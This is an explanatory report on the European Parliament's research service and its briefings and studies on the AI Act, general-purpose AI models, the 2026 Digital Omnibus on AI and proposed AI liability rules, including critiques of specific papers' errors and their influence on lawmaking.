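# The European Parliamentary Research Service on the AI Act and AI policy

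## What the research service is and how Members use it

The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) is the in-house research department of the European Parliament, the elected chamber that makes EU law jointly with the Council of member-state ministers. Its officials write briefings and studies on all fields of EU policy, answer research questions from Members of the European Parliament (MEPs), and examine proposals from the European Commission, the EU's executive, for Parliament's committees. On artificial intelligence, they have written mostly about the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in force since 1 August 2024, and about proposed rules on compensation for harm from AI, which the Commission has since withdrawn. EPRS also includes the officials who work for the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA), a group of MEPs interested in longer-range technical questions.

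### Why Parliament created it

EPRS opened on 1 November 2013, four years after the Lisbon Treaty made Parliament an equal partner of the Council in most EU lawmaking. Parliament's research support had not kept up with its powers. The Commission has its own experts, and ministers in the Council can call on their national civil services, while an MEP typically had one or two research assistants. Christie (2014), in *Creating the new European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS)*, gives this imbalance as the main reason for creating EPRS and adds that comparisons with the German Bundestag, the House of Commons and the US House of Representatives also supported the change.

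Christie worked for the new service, so that account should be read with some caution, but *A temporal perspective on staff support in the European parliament* (Pegan, 2022) gives much the same history from outside. Pegan interviewed eleven people in 2012, 2013 and 2015, including two secretaries-general and four directors, and read budgets and reports on the institution since the 1950s. This evidence suggests that Parliament's staff structures changed slowly, often well after its powers did. One official recalled "a moment of disorientation" in the 1990s, when Members had gained new functions and the secretariat failed for a time to give them the technical help they needed. Pegan considered EPRS new partly because it gave individual Members a research service, whereas committees and political groups had long had staff of their own.

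Parliament built the department mostly out of parts it already had. The Library had run a modest briefing service for individual Members since 2009. Another part grew out of the Niebler report of 2011, in which Parliament called for an "integrated impact assessment process" to support its committees (EPRS, 2016). An impact assessment is a study of the likely effects of a proposed law and of the alternatives to it. Parliament set up a small service for this in January 2012 and moved it into EPRS the following year. Just over 220 people worked in the department at its launch.

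### The directorates, and where STOA sits

Anders Rasmussen heads EPRS, which has four directorates, according to the European Parliament's *Directorate-General for Parliamentary Research Services* page. The Members' Research Service writes briefings for all MEPs and answers questions from individual ones. In 2014 it had five policy units, none of which covered digital matters, but it has since added one that does. The Library and Knowledge Services directorate runs the reading rooms and databases and answers enquiries from the public. The Resources directorate manages the department's own resources.

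The fourth directorate, Impact Assessment and Foresight, works mainly for committees. EPRS's *About* page lists its six services. One appraises the Commission's impact assessments when a proposal arrives, another evaluates laws already in force, and a third estimates what EU-level action would add. A fourth works on policy foresight, and a fifth on oversight of the European Council, the summit of national leaders. The sixth, the Scientific Foresight Unit, serves STOA.

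The STOA panel consists of elected Members from several committees, who decide what it will study. The unit's civil servants organise the projects and bring in outside experts to do much of the research. A STOA study is therefore published under the EPRS name, although politicians chose its subject.

### The policy departments

Parliament also gets research from its policy departments, which are separate from EPRS. They commission studies for committees and sit in the same part of the administration as the committees' secretariats, an arrangement that Pegan traces to a reform begun in 2003. Parliament has recently reorganised this part of the administration. The European Parliament's *Discharge 2024* (2026), a resolution on its own spending, welcomes the creation of four thematic directorates-general.

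Early in 2026 the two services published within weeks of each other on the Digital Omnibus, a Commission package of November 2025 to amend the EU's digital laws, including the AI Act. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026), consultants at Visionary Analytics, wrote *A Digital Omnibus*, a study that the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) had requested through the Policy Department for Economy and Growth. They interviewed legal and policy experts, had two academics as advisers, and made five recommendations to Parliament, the first of which was to require a clearer justification for each major amendment. A month later Niestadt (2026), of the Members' Research Service, covered the AI part of the package for EPRS in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The eight-page briefing sets out the proposal and the views of its supporters and critics, and makes no recommendations.

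Readers can't see this difference when a news report credits either paper to "the European Parliament", and they can easily miss it on Parliament's own websites. Parliament's Think Tank portal collects the publications of all its research departments. In mid-November 2026, the front page of a newer site, European Parliament Research, showed an EPRS round-up of the plenary session next to policy-department articles on the COP31 climate talks and on gender bias in AI. The surest way to tell is to check the paper's title page, which lists either EPRS or a policy department as publisher.

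### Papers, authors and disclaimers

EPRS says it produces nearly 1,000 research publications a year. The shortest are At a glance notes, which cover a single question in one or two pages. Briefings can be up to 12 pages long and in-depth analyses up to 36, according to a university library's guide to the service (Dunn, 2016). Studies are the most detailed.

The most important briefings for AI law are the Legislation in Progress briefings. Each one covers a single proposed law, explaining the problem behind it, its main provisions, how the Commission prepared it, who supports or opposes it, and what happens next. EPRS issues new editions as the law progresses. The September 2024 edition of Tambiama Madiega's briefing on the AI Act still had its 2021 reference number, so anyone who quotes such a briefing needs to give the date of the edition as well as the title.

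EPRS writes most of its briefings on its own initiative, to have something ready on every substantial proposal before Members ask. An individual MEP can also put a question to the Members' Research Service through a hotline and get a tailored, confidential reply. When the Commission sends an impact assessment with a proposal, EPRS routinely appraises the assessment's methods. If the committee finds the Commission's work inadequate, it can request a complementary impact assessment to fill the gaps, or an assessment of amendments it is considering. EPRS's *Expertise for better law-making* page also offers evaluations of existing laws and assessments of new technology.

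EPRS staff write the notes and briefings, but studies may be written by staff or by outside authors. EPRS's own evaluation unit produced Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke (2024), on the clauses in EU laws that call for a later review, while an outside law professor wrote the 2024 study on liability for AI. Consultants or academics under contract usually write the policy-department studies. The EPRS name on a cover therefore does not show that Parliament's own staff did the analysis.

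Every paper carries a disclaimer, whoever wrote it. Under EPRS's standard wording, the document is background material for Members and staff, its content is "the sole responsibility of its author(s)", and no opinion in it should be taken as an official position of Parliament. The policy departments use a similar formula. The reason is constitutional as much as legal, since Parliament takes a position when its Members vote, and an official or a consultant cannot take one for them. A study that recommends stricter rules is therefore evidence of what its author thinks and of what Members had in front of them, but not of what a majority wants.

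Niestadt's briefing also discloses that AI was used "to improve the readability of the text" and that the author reviewed any AI-generated content. It does not identify the tool or the passages. The disclosure has no evident connection with EPGenAI Hub, the platform that Parliament was testing for MEPs and staff in July 2026. *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes that project as a way to stop offices from pasting draft laws into public chatbots, so it concerns drafting more than research.

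### What is known about use

Nearly all MEPs use the service at some point. Anthony Teasdale, its first Director-General, reported in slides from 2019 that EPRS had answered 16,500 research enquiries from 93% of Members during the 2014–2019 parliamentary term. Parliament had 751 seats, so that is about 22 enquiries per seat, or four to five a year. In the same period, EPRS did evaluation work for 20 committees, and its electronic pages were viewed 15 million times.

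These are the department's own figures. They cover a term that ended before the Commission proposed the AI Act and are not broken down by subject, so they do not directly measure demand for work on AI. The 93% includes Members who asked once in five years as well as those who asked every week, and an enquiry may be a request for a date or for a long analysis. The figures also do not show what Members did with the answers. Because replies are confidential, outsiders cannot compare them with the amendments Members later tabled. Page views include visits by students, lobbyists and journalists.

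In a presentation of its services, EPRS describes its scrutiny work with committees as "impacting the legislative process". In the same presentation, it sets a goal of creating "a reflex in Members' offices" to begin their research with EPRS material, which suggests that its managers did not think offices were doing so routinely yet.

Academic work gives that doubt some support. Elomäki and Haapala (2023), in *Politics of expertise in the European Parliament*, drew on 133 interviews from the 2014–2019 and 2019–2024 terms, most of them with MEPs, political-group staff and Members' assistants. The interviewees often discussed the expertise of their groups and offices and of outside bodies such as interest groups, but rarely mentioned that of Parliament's administration. Large political groups relied on their own advisers and networks, while smaller groups tended to be more positive about the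 administration's work. Officials said they struggled to get MEPs to read what they produced.

This is better evidence than a count of enquiries, but it has limits. The interviews came from a project on gender in the political groups, and the general guide included direct questions about outside expertise but none about the research service, so interviewees may not have mentioned it simply because nobody asked. The one detailed example concerns a policy department rather than the research service, and describes officials taking care to keep studies on economic policy acceptable to both left and right. Pegan's study does not settle the matter either, because it explains how staff support developed but does not measure its use, and none of the eleven interviewees was a sitting MEP.

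Showing influence would require more traceable evidence, such as a committee that requested a study and then acted on it, a rapporteur (the MEP who drafts the committee's report and leads negotiations for it) who cited a paper in support of an amendment, or a passage of law that matches a proposal first made in an EPRS text. Even a match could mean only that the author and the legislators had listened to the same people.

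### The AI Act and how the EU makes law

The AI Act regulates AI systems mainly according to their use, and people usually describe it as having four levels of risk. The highest level covers practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring. The second covers high-risk systems, which companies may sell only if the systems meet requirements such as those on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Some of these are stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes like recruitment or credit scoring, and others are safety parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The third level requires transparency, so a chatbot's provider must make sure that users know they are dealing with a machine. The fourth covers everything else, from spam filters to most video games, and imposes few if any new obligations.

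General-purpose AI (GPAI) models do not fit well into this scheme because they can do many distinct tasks and developers build them into many different systems, so the Act gives them separate rules. All providers must document their models and pass information to the companies that build on them, with some exceptions for open-source releases. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models, must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations). The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises the GPAI rules.

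An EU law of this kind begins with a proposal from the Commission, which goes to Parliament and the Council at the same time. In Parliament, one or more committees take charge, appoint rapporteurs, and vote on a report with amendments. Once the full Parliament has approved the report as its negotiating mandate and the Council has settled its position, negotiators from the two bodies meet with the Commission in talks called trilogues. Parliament and the Council must both adopt the resulting text. It enters into force soon after publication, but many of its provisions may not apply until years later.

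The AI part of the omnibus went through these steps unusually fast. The Commission published it on 19 November 2025, and the Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026. Five days later, IMCO and the civil liberties committee adopted a joint report by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The amending law followed within the year. The March edition of Niestadt's briefing records the committee vote, so it came too late to inform that vote, but Members could still use it for the plenary vote and the trilogues.

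## The briefings on the AI Act and general-purpose models

EPRS has followed the AI Act in one long Legislation in Progress briefing, revised several times since 2021, and in two-page notes on narrower questions such as enforcement. A separate briefing covers the Digital Omnibus on AI. General-purpose AI (GPAI) models are useful to trace through all these papers because the Commission left them out of its 2021 proposal and the final Act gave them their own chapter.

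### Four editions of one briefing

EPRS posted the first edition, *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2021), on 18 November 2021, about seven months after the Commission published its proposal. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, which was already a problem for companies whose products had no single purpose. In a joint letter posted that October, the European Enterprises Alliance complained that it was unclear who was responsible for what. The hardest case was when a customer used a company's general-purpose tool or open-source model for something high-risk.

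By June 2023 ChatGPT had been public for half a year, and Parliament had just adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Madiega (2023), in that month's edition of *Artificial intelligence act*, mentioned GPAI on the first page and described two rival ways of dealing with it. The Council wanted to leave the requirements to implementing acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts later. Parliament wanted to put duties in the law itself. Providers of "foundation models", large models that other developers adapt to their own purposes, would have to assess and reduce risks, register the models in an EU database, and give companies building on them the information they needed. Generative models like ChatGPT would face further duties, such as publishing information about copyrighted training data. (The edition has a slip here: its overview puts the Council's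 position in December 2021, a year too early, while the body has the right date.)

Parliament's page for the briefing *Artificial intelligence act* presents the fourth edition, which EPRS issued on 2 September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force. This edition (Madiega, 2024) no longer uses the term "foundation model" and instead explains the Act's definition of a GPAI model and its two sets of duties. Every provider must have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the content it used for training, and a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission and keep the models secure.

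The fourth edition doesn't point out that the final duties leave out the EU database Parliament wanted for these models, or that the computing threshold for systemic risk is new. Madiega had cut the account of the two negotiating positions to a few sentences, so a Member who wanted to know what Parliament had won or given up on GPAI also needed the June 2023 text. The comments from industry and campaign groups on the 2021 proposal stayed in, mostly unchanged except that they are now in the past tense.

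The fourth edition also misstates the threshold, defining 10^25 FLOPs as "floating-point operations per second", a measure of computing speed. The Act counts the total operations used in training. A machine that performs 10^18 operations per second would reach that total in about 116 days. No computer can perform 10^25 operations in one second, so no model would meet the threshold as Madiega words it. The mistake matters more because the same briefing reports an academic's objection that the threshold is too high, which readers can't judge without knowing what it measures.

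### The March 2023 note

EPRS published its first separate note on general-purpose models on 30 March 2023, while Parliament's committees were still working on their amendments and about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 (European Parliament, 2023). *General-purpose artificial intelligence* (Madiega, 2023) identified the main gap in the Commission's proposal, which had no specific provisions on the technology. It also reported scientists' warning that a law based on intended purpose would regulate particular applications but not the model underneath them.

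Madiega then set out four proposals from researchers:

- Helberger and Diakopoulos wanted a separate risk category for general-purpose systems, with its own duties. They also wanted monitoring of systemic risk similar to that in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.
- Hacker, Engel and Mauer wanted the law to concentrate on specific high-risk applications, with duties on transparency, risk management and non-discrimination. They would have extended the platform law's content-moderation rules to general-purpose AI.
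- Küspert, Moës and Dunlop put the emphasis on lasting rules that took account of open-source releases, different business models and the long chain of companies between a model and its users.
- Engler and Renda preferred softer commitments for providers, such as a voluntary code. They also wanted to discourage providers from giving customers access to their models for high-risk uses, and to make clear who in the chain was responsible for what.

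Helberger and Diakopoulos's proposal came closest to the final Act, which has separate rules for GPAI and extra duties for models with systemic risk. The Act also has a code of practice, as Engler and Renda suggested, but attaches it to binding duties. These similarities are not evidence that the note influenced anyone, because the researchers had made their proposals in public and other groups, including the Future of Life Institute, were also pressing lawmakers to cover general-purpose AI.

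The note is weaker on what these models are. Madiega divided AI into narrow systems, which perform specific tasks, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can handle many kinds of intellectual work, reason in the abstract and cope with the unfamiliar. The note then described GPAI models as "a new wave of AGI technologies". The definition that lawmakers later put in the Act is much less demanding. It covers models trained on large amounts of data "using self-supervision at scale", which roughly means that they learn from the data itself and not from labels added by people. The model must show "significant generality", perform many distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for building into other products. It does not have to reason in the abstract, so a model can come under the GPAI rules while falling well short of AGI. A Member who relied on the note could have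 thought that Parliament was about to regulate something much closer to human intelligence.

EPRS seems to have dropped the phrase quickly. In June, *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2023) used almost the same wording but referred to a new wave of "general-purpose AI" technologies.

### The code of practice and enforcement

After the Act entered into force, the notes focused on how companies and authorities would apply it. The Act states the duties of GPAI providers in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) described the final version in August 2025. Independent experts chosen by the Commission had drafted its 40 measures, and the first round had nearly 1,400 participants. The code missed its legal deadline of 2 May 2025. Large technology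 companies disagreed about the code, and Meta refused to sign it.

Marcelin and Apraxine gave much of their limited space to copyright, though only five of the 40 measures concern it. They explained what rights-holders and model providers each wanted, quoted part of one measure, and described the dispute over robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers which pages of a website to avoid. They also mentioned that a researcher had listed six alternatives to it. For the safety and security chapter, they listed the underlying legal duties, such as evaluating models and reducing systemic risks, and quoted experts on the importance of safety, but they did not describe any of the chapter's measures.

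One reason for that choice is that copyright duties apply to all GPAI providers, while the safety duties apply only to those with the most capable models. Another is that the copyright dispute is easy to illustrate. But the briefing does not tell Members which dangers a company must test for, or what should happen if it finds one.

Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, is more useful on who checks that companies comply. He describes a hybrid model in which national authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, while the Commission alone enforces those on GPAI models, through the AI Office. Each member state needs a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that assess high-risk systems before sale, and a market surveillance authority, which checks products already on the market and can impose fines. The surveillance authority is also the national contact point.

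Member states had to name these authorities by 2 August 2025. In March 2026, the Commission's list had contact points for only 8 of the 27. Some of the other 19 may have chosen an authority without yet appearing on the list, but Members still had reason to doubt that enforcement would be even across the EU, a concern that researchers cited in the note had also raised.

Marcelin gave no start date for the Commission's own powers over GPAI providers. They took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

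### The omnibus briefing as an example

The March 2026 edition of Niestadt's briefing on the Digital Omnibus on AI follows the usual order of a longer EPRS paper, from "Issue" to "Next steps in the legislative process". It has separate headings for the earlier positions of Parliament and of other EU institutions.

The section on points of view covers more than a dozen organisations and authors, who don't divide neatly into two camps. Telecoms companies wanted an even longer delay to the high-risk rules than the Commission had proposed. The technology association CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta according to a footnote, wanted fixed dates. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay and to several other changes. The EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim but opposed deleting a duty to register certain AI systems. Doctors and civil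 society groups also objected to that deletion. Niestadt attributes these views carefully but does not say which are convincing, so the section is more useful for learning what each group wanted than for judging their arguments.

Niestadt comes closest to criticism when she notes that the Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, on the ground that the amendments were "technical in nature". She cites the Commission's own guidance, which requires an assessment when a proposal is likely to have a major impact or when there is a choice between policy options. She adds that Parliament had asked in September 2025 for impact assessments of all legislative proposals, and that the consultations on this one were "quite brief". She does not say that the Commission should have carried out an assessment, but its guidance suggests it should have, because there were obvious alternatives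 to delaying the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems by more than a year, including a shorter delay.

Her treatment of the expected savings is less careful. She relays the Commission's estimate that the changes could save "up to €429.5 million" a year in administrative costs, with three parts:

- €222.75 million from changing the duty to ensure AI literacy, meaning that staff know enough about AI to use it properly;
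- between €68 million and €204 million from delaying the high-risk rules;
- €2.5 million from extending small companies' simpler rules to somewhat larger firms.

These add up to between €293.25 million and €429.25 million. The headline figure matches only the top of the range, to within a quarter of a million euros, and the bottom is almost a third lower. Niestadt provides all the numbers but doesn't add them up. Counting the delay as a yearly saving is also odd, since companies save that money only until the rules apply.

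### How the briefing compares with the law

The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), differs from the Commission's proposal on many of the points in the briefing. In *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the law firm Cuatrecasas traced where the changes came from. The table combines the firm's comparison, the text of the law and Niestadt's account.

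| Subject | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Council and Parliament, March 2026 | Law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk rules | Depends on when standards or other tools are ready, with final deadlines | Both want fixed dates | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for systems in products |
| AI literacy | Commission and member states promote it; no duty on companies | Parliament wants companies to support it | Companies must support it, but need not guarantee any set level |
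| Registration of systems in high-risk areas that providers judge not to be high-risk | No registration | Both want simplified registration | Simplified registration |
| Use of sensitive personal data to correct bias | Where necessary | Both want "strictly necessary" | Where strictly necessary |
| Extra time to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | Six months | Council six, Parliament three | Four months, until 2 December 2026 |
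| AI Office supervision of systems built on GPAI models | When one provider makes both | Council adds companies in the same group | Includes companies in the same group, with exceptions |
| AI-generated sexual images without consent | No new ban | Both want a ban | Ban from 2 December 2026, along with one on child sexual abuse material |

In six of the seven rows, the Council or Parliament had already put forward the eventual solution by March. The exception is the four months for marking content, a compromise nobody had proposed by then. Niestadt's closing pages, which report the positions of the Council and the committees, were therefore a much better guide to the law than her list of the proposal's main points. The savings estimate also lost much of its basis, because more than half of the top figure depended on lifting the literacy duty from companies, and the law kept a weaker version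 of that duty.

The briefing's account of the procedure became outdated even faster. Eight days after the committees voted, the full Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by a much smaller margin, 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act*. The Council gave its final approval by the end of the month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the law entered into force on 27 July.

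EPRS posted the briefing on its blog on 12 February and later added the May deal and the June vote to that page. But the introduction above those additions still described Parliament as "expected to vote its negotiating position" in March, so Niestadt's page gave two incompatible accounts of the law's status.

Marcelin and Killmayer (2025), in *AI Act implementation timeline*, expected the Act "in its current state" to be fully effective by 2027. They also warned that the technical standards companies needed were running late, which became one of the main reasons for the delay. The October 2026 update, EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), moves full application to 2 August 2028. It reports that one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had appeared that month and that the Commission had not yet requested any for GPAI models. It also says that Parliament and the Council adopted the omnibus on 29 May 2026,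 which can't be right, since Parliament did not approve the deal until 16 June and the law is dated 8 July.

Parts of some older EPRS papers are now out of date. The fourth edition of the AI Act briefing and the 2025 note on the code both said that the Commission could approve a code of practice by implementing act, giving it general validity across the EU. The omnibus has since removed that power, but providers can still rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate.

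### Traces of use by Members

Timing is the clearest sign of how EPRS intended its briefings to be used. It labelled its note on Parliament's negotiating position "Plenary – June 2023" and set out the committees' GPAI rules for Members in one paragraph before they voted. The omnibus briefing also came out before the plenary vote of March 2026, but publication dates do not show how many Members used either paper or whether it affected anyone's vote.

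Niestadt also refers readers to the Legislative Train Schedule, Parliament's online tracker for proposed laws, for later developments. The reference helps readers follow the legislation, but it is not evidence that Members relied on the briefing.

Marcelin and Apraxine cite a July 2025 statement in which the co-chairs of the working group on the AI Act, set up jointly by the internal market and civil liberties committees, welcomed the final code. EPRS papers also cite each other. For example, the June 2023 briefing lists the March note as supporting analysis. But none of these papers gives an example of the working group using EPRS research, or of it being cited by the rapporteurs on the original Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, or those on the omnibus, Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara. Any such citations are more likely to be in the explanatory statements of committee reports,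 the justifications for amendments, or the working group's own records.

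## The studies on liability for harm caused by AI

The AI Act sets rules for how companies make and use AI safely, but it does not provide compensation for people harmed by AI systems. Liability law covers that, and EPRS has worked on it mainly for the legal affairs committee (JURI).

### One accident under different rules

In October 2024, the Dutch government gave the example of an AI vacuum cleaner bumping into a baby chair, in comments collected in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). If this happened in a café and the child was hurt, the parents wouldn't be able to tell whether the software had failed to recognise the chair or had recognised it but the steering had failed.

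Under fault-based liability, the parents must prove that the injury occurred, that someone was at fault, and that the fault caused the injury. The café owner may have followed the instructions. If the manufacturer made a mistake, the evidence is in code and test records that the parents have never seen.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, still required victims to prove fault but made parts of it easier to prove. A court could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, and if the company refused, the court could presume that it had breached its duty. Once the victim had established a breach, the court could also presume that the breach had caused the system's output or its failure to produce one. The company could rebut both presumptions.

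The parents in the café would gain little from this. A vacuum cleaner is unlikely to be high-risk, so they probably could not use the disclosure rule, and they would get the second presumption only if the judge found it "excessively difficult" for them to prove the link. They would still have to show that the software, rather than the steering, caused the collision. The Dutch government feared that the conditions would make it harder to bring a claim in the Netherlands than it already was.

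Under strict liability, the parents need to show only that the machine hurt the child, and nobody has to explain the software to them. The law specifies in advance who pays. If that is the café owner, she pays even if she was careful, but she can insure herself and try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

The family might also have a claim under the Product Liability Directive, which since 1985 has made producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, though the victim must prove the defect. According to MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive*, the revised version that the Council adopted on 10 October 2024 includes software. The revision also has its own disclosure rules and presumptions, so it would probably help this family more than the AI Liability Directive. It would not help a job applicant whom a recruitment system rejected because of her sex, since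 it does not cover discrimination. Much of the later dispute was about whether gaps like that one justified a second law.

### The 2020 estimate

EPRS estimated the value of common EU liability rules for AI two years before the Commission proposed any. *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (Evas, 2020) is a European added value assessment, which estimates what an EU law would gain over separate national ones. Evas compared the rules of 19 member states and expected national practice to diverge if the EU did nothing. She estimated that by 2030 EU action could be worth €54.8 billion through extra research and development in AI, or around €498.3 billion with broader effects included. Both figures also appear in *EPRS's New Study on Civil Liability Regime for AI*, a summary from the time.

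Nearly nine-tenths of the larger figure therefore comes from the broader effects, such as fewer accidents, better health and higher tax revenue. These are hard to credit to a liability law, because they depend on people using much more AI and on that AI being safer than what it replaces. The research figure relies on the simpler idea that legal certainty and public trust encourage companies to invest. On similar reasoning, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2019) had expected EU output to be just 0.04% higher by 2030.

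Evas built on that study and on a 2018 study of automated vehicles. In her introduction, reproduced in Civile.it's *Dossier sulle responsabilità da Intelligenza artificiale* (2020), she said that both gave "only very partial results" and that readers should treat her own figures as preliminary. Nevertheless, the Brussels think tank CEPS (2025) was still using the larger figure in February 2025 to argue for EU liability rules.

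The Commission's draft impact assessment estimated a much smaller benefit, between €500 million and €1.1 billion, according to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022). Even Evas's smaller figure is about fifty times the top of that range. The two estimates measure different things because the Commission counted only the added value of the AI market in 2025 and assumed milder rules. Still, the gap is so wide that neither estimate is much use as a forecast.

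The resolution that the European Parliament (2020) adopted on 20 October lists the assessment among the documents taken into account. Members asked for a regulation that would make operators of high-risk AI strictly liable, require them to have insurance and limit compensation. The resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020).

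Evas's figures are unlikely to have prompted that request. The rapporteur, the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss, had already set out detailed recommendations for a regulation in *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on a Civil liability regime* (Voss, 2020) on 4 May, before EPRS released the assessment on 25 September. The assessment could still have reassured Members who already agreed with Voss, or given them a number to quote.

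### The 2023 briefing

The Commission proposed less than Parliament had asked for. Madiega (2023) described the proposal in *Artificial intelligence liability directive* that February. By then, JURI had again made Voss its rapporteur. The Commission chose a directive, which leaves more to national law than a regulation does. It postponed the question of strict liability to a review five years after member states were due to apply the rules, and decided against reversing the burden of proof because this might discourage innovation.

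Madiega's survey of opinion is a good guide to the arguments that followed. The consumer organisation BEUC thought victims would still find it practically impossible to prove fault. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, wanted strict liability for high-risk and general-purpose systems. The App Association and the Developers Alliance warned that the rules would discourage innovators, and the App Association also expected higher insurance costs. Academics pointed out that national judges would still decide what counted as fault, so the same accident could have different outcomes in different countries.

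The briefing is less reliable on the central legal point, the presumption of causality. Madiega writes that the first condition is proof that a breach of duty "caused the damage", but a victim who could prove that would not need the presumption. At this step, the proposal required proof only of the breach. The victim also had to prove that the AI system's output, or lack of one, led to the damage. The court would presume only the link between the breach and the output. Madiega states the other conditions correctly, but a Member who read only the first would have misunderstood the directive's purpose.

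### What Hacker proposed

Work on the file then paused for the AI Act. When JURI returned to it, Parliament and the Council had almost finished revising the Product Liability Directive, and several governments and MEPs doubted that they needed another law. The committee requested a complementary impact assessment to examine those doubts, according to Noerr's *AI Liability Directive* (2024). It also asked about strict liability, the definition of AI, the risk categories, and whether the rules should extend to other software.

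On 19 September 2024, EPRS published *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence* (Hacker, 2024), a study by Philipp Hacker, an outside law professor. Hacker reviewed the Commission's assessment for missing options and costs. He also compared the proposal with the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive to look for harms that none of the three would cover.

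He found that the Commission had not properly considered a regulation, strict liability with a cap on compensation, or a full reversal of the burden of proof that companies could rebut. It had also cut short its analysis of costs and benefits, especially for strict liability, and had left out AI's water and energy use.

The Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board had made some of the same points in April 2022, when it gave a draft of the assessment a "positive with reservations" opinion. The Board found the options incomplete, asked why Parliament's idea of reversing the burden of proof was missing, and considered the benefits poorly supported. Tables attached to the European Commission document show part of the problem with the benefits. Officials assumed that their preferred option would raise the value of the affected market by 5%, based on a supporting study that had found gains of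 5–7% from packages that included some strict liability. The preferred option included none, and officials guessed that using the bottom of the range would allow for the difference.

Hacker's main answer to the doubters was that the revised Product Liability Directive did not adequately cover discrimination, violations of personality rights or purely financial losses. He recommended going well beyond the Commission's text. He wanted to replace the "high-risk" category with "high-impact" systems, because the AI Act's list reflects risks to society and misses some systems that can seriously harm an individual. Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability* lists his proposed additions, which include general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, autonomous vehicles, and insurance uses beyond health and life cover. Under his proposal, if the provider of a general-purpose model had failed to evaluate it or reduce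 its systemic risks as the AI Act requires, a court could presume that this failure led to the harmful output.

He wrote that strict liability would simplify compensation and make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause, but could also discourage smaller firms, invite vexatious claims and keep useful products off the market. He therefore discussed a mixed system. The case for strict liability was clearest for AI practices that the Act bans, since anyone using them is already breaking the law. Elsewhere, liability would still depend on fault, with presumptions to help the victim, though he wanted lawmakers to consider strict liability for certain other systems too.

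Under some of his smaller changes, a victim who was not a competitor could get evidence by showing only that damage had occurred and an AI system was involved. The company would have to present the evidence in a form that consumers or their lawyers could understand. Companies in the supply chain would share liability equally unless they proved otherwise, and a large supplier could not use a contract to stop a smaller customer from recovering its share.

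His broadest recommendation was to turn the directive into a regulation on liability for all software. The revised Product Liability Directive already treated AI and other software alike, and someone harmed by a complicated conventional program can have just as much trouble proving what went wrong. A regulation would also apply directly, so the 27 member states would not each write their own version.

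### The objections

The Council of the European Union document of 17 October contains comments that 14 member states wrote within a month of the study's publication. Denmark explicitly objected to the software proposal. It feared that suppliers of low-risk products would have to pay for safeguards meant for high-risk ones, and wanted to limit the directive to high-risk AI. Hacker's point about conventional software explains why a victim might need help, but it doesn't address who should pay for those safeguards.

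France preferred not to resume negotiations. It argued that its courts could already order the disclosure of evidence and presume causation, and that a majority of member states had expressed serious reservations at a meeting in May. Czechia worried that new rules on fault could draw attention away from national strict-liability rules that were better for victims. Finland strongly opposed disclosure before a trial. Most of these objections were to the Commission's draft, but they would have applied more strongly to Hacker's version, which would have changed national law more.

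Some of the comments supported him. Latvia cited pages 27 to 29 of the study when it asked colleagues to consider strict liability, particularly for banned systems. Belgium also objected that the directive gave nothing to victims of banned systems. Even France questioned why the proposal left out the providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

Lawyers mostly worried about whether the ideas would work. Linklaters called some of them "extremely far-reaching and controversial", especially strict liability and the switch to a regulation. MediaLaws found a gap in Hacker's plan for software. He would have allowed a presumption for ordinary software where the victim found causation excessively difficult to prove, but the proposal judged that difficulty by features of AI, such as autonomy and opacity. Courts would have had no test for a program without those features. MediaLaws also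 complained that he had listed the benefits and dangers of strict liability without saying how to balance them. That criticism is fair for most systems, but he did make a choice for banned ones.

### A critic as assessor

Hacker had already published an unfavourable assessment of the Commission's proposal when EPRS hired him to assess it for JURI. He posted *The European AI Liability Directives* (Hacker, 2022), subtitled "Critique of a Half-Hearted Approach and Lessons for the Future", in November 2022, two months after the Commission's announcement.

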